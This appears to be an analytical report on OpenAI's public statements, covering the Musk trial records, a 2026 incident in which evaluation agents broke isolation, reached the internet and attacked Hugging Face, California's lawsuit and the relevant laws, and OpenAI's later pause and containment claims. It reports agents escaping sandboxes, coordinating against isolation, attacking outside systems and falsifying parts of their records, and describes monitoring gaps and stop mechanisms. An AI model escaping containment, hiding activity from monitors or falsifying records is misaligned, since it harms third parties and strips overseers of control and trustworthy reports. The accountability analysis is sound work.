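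The New Yorker reported that Holden Karnofsky, then an OpenAI director, had voted against the capped-profit conversion because he thought it undervalued the nonprofit, and that the company recorded his vote as an abstention, apparently without his consent. In response, OpenAI produced minutes recording an abstention and said that several employees remembered it that way. The minutes can't settle a dispute about their own accuracy, but notes from the time support Karnofsky.

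Several of the accusers now compete with Altman. Amodei runs Anthropic, Karnofsky, his brother-in-law, works there, and Sutskever founded his own AI company. Rivalry may explain why they talked to reporters, but it doesn't explain why Amodei and Sutskever wrote things down while they still worked at OpenAI. Sutskever also stood to lose money if his complaint damaged the company, because he owned a stake that is now worth about $7 billion. Mowshowitz, a harsh critic of Altman, thought the article was mostly fair but tended to make ordinary events look suspicious. He also found Altman's account of the break with Musk more accurate than Musk's.

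The evidence makes the board's complaint credible, because several people who worked closely with Altman described the same habit independently enough that a single grudge can't explain their accounts. But the evidence doesn't show that any particular public statement by OpenAI was a lie.

### How the records reached the public

A private note is good evidence of what its author believed that day, because the author had little reason to mislead himself. But the author's opponents choose which notes the public reads.

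Both sides in the trial omitted parts of the private records. Musk's lawyers wrote that in September 2017 he insisted OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". In the full notes of the call, he asks how to "transition from non-profit" to something philanthropic that would be a "B-corp or C-corp or something". OpenAI published those notes to show what Musk had cut. But its post on Brockman's journal leaves out his question to himself that same month, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", and his later remark that "it would be nice to be making the billions". His stake in OpenAI is now worth close to $30 billion. *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'* (Atkins, 2026) reported that Brockman wrote the question days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit.

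A damning line is much weaker evidence when someone has searched for it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an honest founder writes something that looks damning on one page in 1,000, and a dishonest founder on one page in 100. A damning line on a randomly chosen page is then strong evidence of dishonesty, with a likelihood ratio of 10. But a lawyer who searches 2,000 pages has an 86 percent chance (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰) of finding at least one such line in the honest founder's notes and is almost certain to find one in the dishonest founder's, so the ratio drops to about 1.2. The mere existence of an embarrassing sentence in Brockman's journal therefore proves very little. This objection applies less to the 2022 plan, because it describes a definite objective that OpenAI later pursued in public, and the surrounding context is unlikely to reverse its meaning.

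Selective disclosure also distorts comparisons between companies. Neither Anthropic nor Google has faced a trial over its founding promises that gave this kind of access to its leaders' private messages, so the public doesn't know how their records would look. Ranking OpenAI below them because of Brockman's diary would partly reflect which company was sued. The trial revealed some of Musk's messages from 2017, but very little about how xAI sets its safety rules.

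Even a complete search finds only what people wrote down and kept. Sutskever sent his evidence to the other directors as disappearing messages because he feared Altman. Executives who watched lawyers read Brockman's journal to a jury may now keep fewer notes, which would leave less to find in the next lawsuit.

The attorneys general can check private records without waiting for a rival to sue. California relied on documents OpenAI supplied when it decided not to object to the reorganization, and it made that decision conditional on their accuracy. Its officials can meet senior executives every quarter and members of the nonprofit's board twice a year. They have less reason than Musk to pick out the most damaging sentence, and they can compare what OpenAI tells them with what it announces. The public won't see most of that material, but it will get the company's own report, at least once a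 year, on progress toward its mission.

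## OpenAI's assurances about containment and California's lawsuit

Private messages can show whether OpenAI's founders believed their promises, but a statement about present safety can be false when a company makes it, whatever its executives believe. OpenAI had told the public that it tested its models in secure, monitored conditions. In July 2026, during an evaluation, AI agents running on its models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California has since sued OpenAI, and a court may have to compare the company's statements with its conduct.

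### What OpenAI had said

OpenAI's statements about containment varied in how much they claimed. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote in its Preparedness Framework that it would require safeguards "during development" for any model that reached the Critical level of danger. This commitment applied only to models at that level. *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk* (Coulton, 2025) reports that the company said in December that its strategy was to "mitigate risk through layered safety stack". That description is so vague that events could hardly prove it false.

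OpenAI (2026) came closer to a checkable report on May 28, 2026, when it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit California's AI law and the European code of practice. The company wrote that this framework and the older one "together describe OpenAI's practices". Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, a weak secondary source, reports that these practices include sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) with restricted outbound access. After the attack, OpenAI (2026) made a stronger claim in its first public account, dated July 21.

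| Date | Channel | Substance | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Preparedness Framework | Safeguards during development for Critical models | Conditional commitment |
| December 10, 2025 | Announcement | A "layered safety stack" | Promise, too vague to check |
| February 5, 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex system card | OpenAI monitored internal use only after the fact | Report, unflattering to OpenAI |
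| May 28, 2026 | Frontier Governance Framework | Sandboxes with restricted outbound access | Report |
| July 21, 2026 | Post about the attack | "Our benchmarks run in a highly isolated environment" | Report, made after the attack |

The February entry counts somewhat in OpenAI's favor because that system card disclosed gaps in the company's monitoring, though few customers read far enough to learn of them.

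### What METR and OpenAI found

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had audited Anthropic's 90 percent forecast, to its offices, where they spent six days examining the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

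That settles whether the isolation held, but METR's report contains much less about monitoring. OpenAI limited the investigation to a few weeks around the attack and excluded earlier breaches during training, its own response and its planned repairs. METR did not check OpenAI's separate report. OpenAI could also redact anything that wasn't public, although METR wrote that it had noted every important redaction it knew of. The investigators admitted that they had considered whether a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some drafting decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

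The best evidence about monitoring is therefore OpenAI's own account, which is credible because it reflects badly on the company. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on August 26, agents left their first unauthorized message on May 12 and first reached the internet on May 26. One OpenAI team saw signs of both in late May. On July 5, security staff responded to an outage the agents had caused, but those leading the response didn't understand that agents had been communicating and getting online. They repaired the system, and OpenAI resumed the evaluations. The agents broke out again within days, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also reported.

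OpenAI had built monitors to check models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but "these monitors did not run on the evaluations in this incident". It later calculated that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A week earlier, OpenAI had explained that it focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which was staff use of its best models and the training of new ones. This left gaps in its monitoring of tests of models' hacking ability, which were run with some of the models' usual safeguards switched off.

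OpenAI published the May framework, which described its restricted sandboxes, two days after an agent had escaped the restrictions. The description was still literally true, because OpenAI did restrict outbound access and the agents got around the restriction through previously unknown flaws. The people who wrote the framework probably did not know of the escape. But if they had asked the research teams whether the sandboxes were containing the agents, they might have learned of it within a week, and OpenAI could have corrected the impression in June.

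The phrase "highly isolated environment" is harder to defend, since OpenAI used it in the present tense when it already knew that hundreds of agents had escaped. Readers can't have concluded that the isolation had worked, because OpenAI described the escape in the same post. OpenAI's silence on July 21 about the breaches in May and June was more misleading, because it made the attack look like a sudden failure of a sound system. OpenAI may not yet have connected those breaches to the attack, as its investigation was a few days old.

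OpenAI also wrote in the July post that its own security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". According to its August timeline, an internal alert on July 19 led staff to the agents, and staff connected the activity with Hugging Face the next day. The post's claim can be accurate and still give OpenAI too much credit, because Hugging Face had announced the intrusion publicly on July 16, and the agents had been inside its systems since July 11.

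### What California alleges

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls on November 16, 2026. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public". It says OpenAI misleadingly claimed to run its experimental tests under strict control with constant oversight, to monitor its models robustly, and to use sandboxes strong enough to keep them from doing damage outside. The state alleges that the company broke its internal policies and kept testing despite having evidence that its safeguards were too weak.

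In the complaint's introduction, the state paraphrases these assurances in stronger terms than OpenAI used in the documents above. A claim of "constant oversight" would be false for a test that no monitor covered, whereas "restricted outbound access" can be true of a sandbox that fails. The state will have to show either that OpenAI made the stronger claims or that its weaker ones gave the public the same impression.

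In the most quoted allegation, the state says OpenAI recently admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) notes that Bonta's press release instead gives the figure as "at least 80".

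It matters what OpenAI counted as a loss of control, because an agent that fetched one forbidden web page and a group of agents that spent days inside another company's servers could each count as one. Leaving more than 50 incidents undisclosed would be deceptive if OpenAI had presented its public list as complete, but less clearly so if it had promised only to report serious cases. On July 28, OpenAI wrote that it had found no other activity as severe or as large as the attack on Hugging Face. That statement could be true even if there were 80 smaller incidents.

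The court has not yet ruled on any of these allegations. The state made them "based on information and belief", a standard legal phrase for claims that a plaintiff still has to prove. Other sources support some of them.

| Subject | What the state alleges | Evidence from METR or OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | OpenAI tested dangerous models in a "flawed and exploitable" environment | METR confirms that isolation between agents failed; OpenAI says it had tested the sandbox and didn't know of the flaws |
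| Monitoring | OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped | OpenAI says a team saw signs in late May and that its monitors did not cover the tests |
| Discovery | OpenAI says it learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face | OpenAI's published timeline credits its own alert on July 19 |
| Number of incidents | OpenAI privately admitted more than 80 | None; the state is describing what OpenAI told it |
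| Knowledge | OpenAI knowingly developed models without adequate safeguards | Some staff knew of breaches; OpenAI says the leaders of the July response did not grasp them |

In the row on discovery, the state attributes to OpenAI an account that OpenAI's own posts contradict. Either the complaint is wrong or the company told investigators something different from what it told the public. The dated messages between OpenAI and Hugging Face would probably settle the question quickly.

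The hardest point for the state to prove will be what OpenAI knew. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI can reply that it could not have foreseen an attack through undiscovered flaws. But the state doesn't need to show that OpenAI could have predicted those particular flaws. Agents had already reached the internet and caused an outage before OpenAI resumed the evaluations in July, so it had reason to expect another attempt.

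*California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded to the suit by saying it had improved safety since the summer. Those improvements are relevant to whether a judge should order the company to change its methods now, but not to whether its earlier statements were accurate. The company had already admitted a safety failure, though not deception, in August, when it said the incident "should never have occurred".

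The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is accurate, OpenAI gave the state less than it gave METR, which received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. However, METR wanted to know how the agents behaved, while the state wants evidence it can use against the company.

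### When a false statement breaks the law

The state is relying mainly on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To prove a practice fraudulent, a prosecutor has to show that a statement was likely to deceive the public, but not that the company meant to deceive anyone or that a particular customer lost money. A literally true statement can be fraudulent if it gives a false impression. Vague praise such as "we take safety seriously" usually isn't, because no reasonable customer relies on it, but a specific claim such as "we monitor every test" carries considerable legal risk.

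The maximum penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 losses of control were one violation, two defendants would owe at most $400,000. If each of a million California users who saw a misleading assurance counted as one, the maximum would be $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to repay money it obtained improperly, surrender related profits and obey a court order on its testing. The order could affect the company more than a $400,000 penalty would.

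Private groups can use the same law, but only if they have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. Four days before Bonta sued, Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits filed their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. They cite incidents at more than one company, including a false tip that Anthropic's model sent to the Philadelphia police. The nonprofits will have to show their own loss before a court considers whether the companies acted unfairly.

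California's AI law, SB 53, would seem the more natural basis for the state's case. The safety framework it requires must cover risks from a company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether the company is complying with its framework. Only the attorney general can enforce it.

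The title page of Bonta's complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the law on public nuisance, but not SB 53. A likely reason is that SB 53 addresses disasters far larger than this attack, in which the agents accessed five customer datasets, according to Hugging Face. SB 53 also requires developers to report only a few kinds of serious incident to the state, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report most of the alleged 80. But it would be unlawful for OpenAI to falsely claim that it was following its framework, even if no catastrophe occurred, and a breach of SB 53 could support the charge of an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

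SB 53 exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest but careless mistake may not be protected. If OpenAI's policy staff believed their description of secure sandboxes but never asked whether the sandboxes were working, the statement was made in good faith, and the dispute would be over whether it was reasonable not to ask.

A duty to follow a framework is also only as strict as the framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) observed that new laws increasingly treat these documents as a way to hold companies to account, and used 65 criteria to assess what twelve of them commit the companies to do. The laws give companies a reason to make weaker commitments. A lawyer who reads "sandboxes with no route to the internet" in a draft will suggest "sandboxes with restricted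 outbound access", which is much easier to defend after an escape.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, resembles SB 53 but is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, so it won't apply to anything OpenAI said about its tests in 2026. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and the penalty for false statements or missing reports rises to $3 million after a first violation.

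Securities law, which also covers private companies, protects investors rather than the public, and its penalties can be much larger. If OpenAI sold shares to a fund while assuring the fund that it monitored all its tests, the fund could sue for fraud but would have to prove that OpenAI lied or was reckless. Once a company offers shares to the public, buyers can sue over false statements in its registration statement without proving either.

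The law's protection for forward-looking statements would not help OpenAI with its assurances about containment, because "our benchmarks run in a highly isolated environment" is not a forecast. The protection covers forecasts that come with meaningful warnings or that the speaker didn't know to be false. It excludes initial public offerings, so it doesn't cover Anthropic's announcement in its registration statement that it expected enough acceleration to meet its own research threshold. Courts can still excuse a forecast in an offering under an older, judge-made doctrine if specific warnings accompanied it.

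Phrasing a claim as an opinion gives a company only partial legal protection. In *Omnicare*, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can mislead if the company omits important facts about its basis. Writing "We believe our test environments are secure" in a registration statement would be risky if the company knew that agents had escaped from one of those environments in May.

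| Law | Statements it covers | Maximum penalty | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Business claims likely to deceive the public | $2,500 per violation, plus repayment and court orders | Vague praise rarely counts |
| SB 53 | Material falsehoods about catastrophic risk or compliance with a framework | $1 million per violation | Exempts reasonable statements made in good faith |
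| RAISE Act | False statements and missing reports by large developers | $1 million at first, then $3 million | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| Securities law, public offerings | Untrue or misleading facts in a registration statement | Investors' losses | Applies only to companies offering shares to the public |
| Securities law, fraud | Falsehoods connected with any sale of shares | Investors' losses | Investors must prove a lie or recklessness |

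### The promise to withhold scaling

After the attack, OpenAI's statements shifted from its current practices to its future plans. On September 6, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that the company would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". He thought no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* noted that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three days earlier. In another post the same day, the company said its researchers were getting 3.1 days of machine work for each day of their own.

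The word "unilaterally" makes Pachocki's promise strong, since Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause that February largely because it wouldn't stop while rivals continued. But "as needed" weakens the promise considerably. Pachocki gave no threshold and named nobody outside OpenAI to decide when it had been met, so it is hard to imagine conduct that would clearly break the promise. In the same essay, he wrote that OpenAI was directing its research toward AI that improves itself, because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier.

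Two weeks later, OpenAI did pause training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18. The pause ran from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It was broader than the one OpenAI had announced in August, a two-week pause in one stage of training for models it intended to release.

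OpenAI says the pause set it back competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), and there is no reason to doubt that. The setback was probably modest, though. Suppose that training and testing its best models normally takes 40 percent of OpenAI's computing power. Stopping that work for 11 days would idle about 1.2 percent of a year's capacity, and less if the company used the machines for other work. The delay to the next model may have mattered more, but it also lasted only days.

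The pause was ambiguous evidence that OpenAI cared about safety, because a company with no such concern would also have had good reasons to stop in late September. OpenAI had just promised tighter containment, and a model had got online again. On September 23, newspapers reported that its agents had tried to break into other organizations' systems, including an Australian government site. Bonta's office announced its investigation that month and served a subpoena on September 30, the day before the pause ended. Another attack during those days could have been ruinous for OpenAI in court.

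Suppose a company sincerely worried about safety would have paused with a probability of 0.9, and one worried only about lawsuits and headlines with a probability of 0.6. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, which raises a listener's confidence in OpenAI's sincerity from 50 percent to 60. The pause was real and fits what Pachocki had written, but it is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do when nobody was investigating.

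How OpenAI handles its largest planned training run could provide stronger evidence. In August, the company put that run on hold until it had more proof that its models were aligned. Keeping it on hold for months, with no new incident to explain the delay, would be a far greater sacrifice than 11 days. Outsiders could judge this only if they knew when the run started and what proof OpenAI had by then.

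OpenAI set itself a related standard during the pause. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it dated September 28, says that "structured safety documentation should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". The pause ended three days later. By its own standard, OpenAI should have had such a document for each run it resumed, and it could publish one with the secrets removed. It did not commit to full safety cases, the most rigorous form of such documentation, which it called an "aspirational north star".

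In late November, OpenAI called for shared limits on AI, arguing that a lab that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors. This argument is consistent with the September promise, but it is a reason to expect OpenAI to use "as needed" sparingly until others agree to shared limits.

### Which November claims outsiders can check

Two days after California sued, OpenAI described its safeguards again, this time with testable figures. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists several of the company's claims: it trains models without internet access, work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has got online, and a central system can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI had introduced Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, on November 9, according to its news page, *Safety*.

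| Claim | Can outsiders check it? | What would check it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier training has no live internet access | They can disprove it but not confirm it | Server logs of websites that agents visit |
| Work stops automatically if a model gets online | No | A staged escape, with an assessor present |
| Output stops within 35 seconds of an order | No | Unannounced drills and a clock |
| OpenAI's strongest models constantly test the containment | Partly | Published findings, with dates and repairs |
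| A review precedes each move from research to staff use to release | Only for release | The dated reviews |
| OpenAI has introduced safety cases | Only if it publishes them | The documents for runs since October 1 |

The only independent check on OpenAI's assurances is evidence from other people's computers. The Next Web described a group of accounts that edited a wiki and shared ways around its restrictions. About half had names suggesting a link to OpenAI, and much of the traffic came from the cloud service OpenAI uses. Neither fact proves that the agents were OpenAI's, since anyone can choose a name and many companies rent the same servers. But OpenAI's monitoring had not revealed the activity. If agents traceable to OpenAI's training appear on a website next month, the claim about offline training will be false, but a month without such agents would be only weak evidence that it is true.

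OpenAI has already published some results of its containment tests. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, dated October 23, reported that OpenAI's own models had found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new paths and communicate between isolated tasks. A company concerned only with reassurance would probably have left these results out. They also show that the environment still had vulnerabilities when the tests began, and only OpenAI knows whether the models have since stopped finding new ones.

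The 35 seconds start only when a person or an automated system gives the order to stop. Under the rules OpenAI described in August, it aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring detected a problem, and staff then had another 30 minutes to determine whether the alarm was false. If those rules still apply to problems that don't trigger the automatic stop, an agent could keep working for an hour and 35 seconds after the problem was first detected.

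Detecting misbehavior may also become harder. Pachocki wrote in September that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring its models' written reasoning was "progressively diminishing", partly because newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down. METR found that the agents in the July attack had falsified parts of their records in about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined, though only on a small scale. An assessor who tests OpenAI's ability to stop its models should therefore also test its ability to detect misbehavior, by planting misbehavior that the monitors don't expect and timing how long OpenAI takes to find it. Four outside organizations that began working inside the company in November could ask for this test, since its monitoring is among the subjects they cover.
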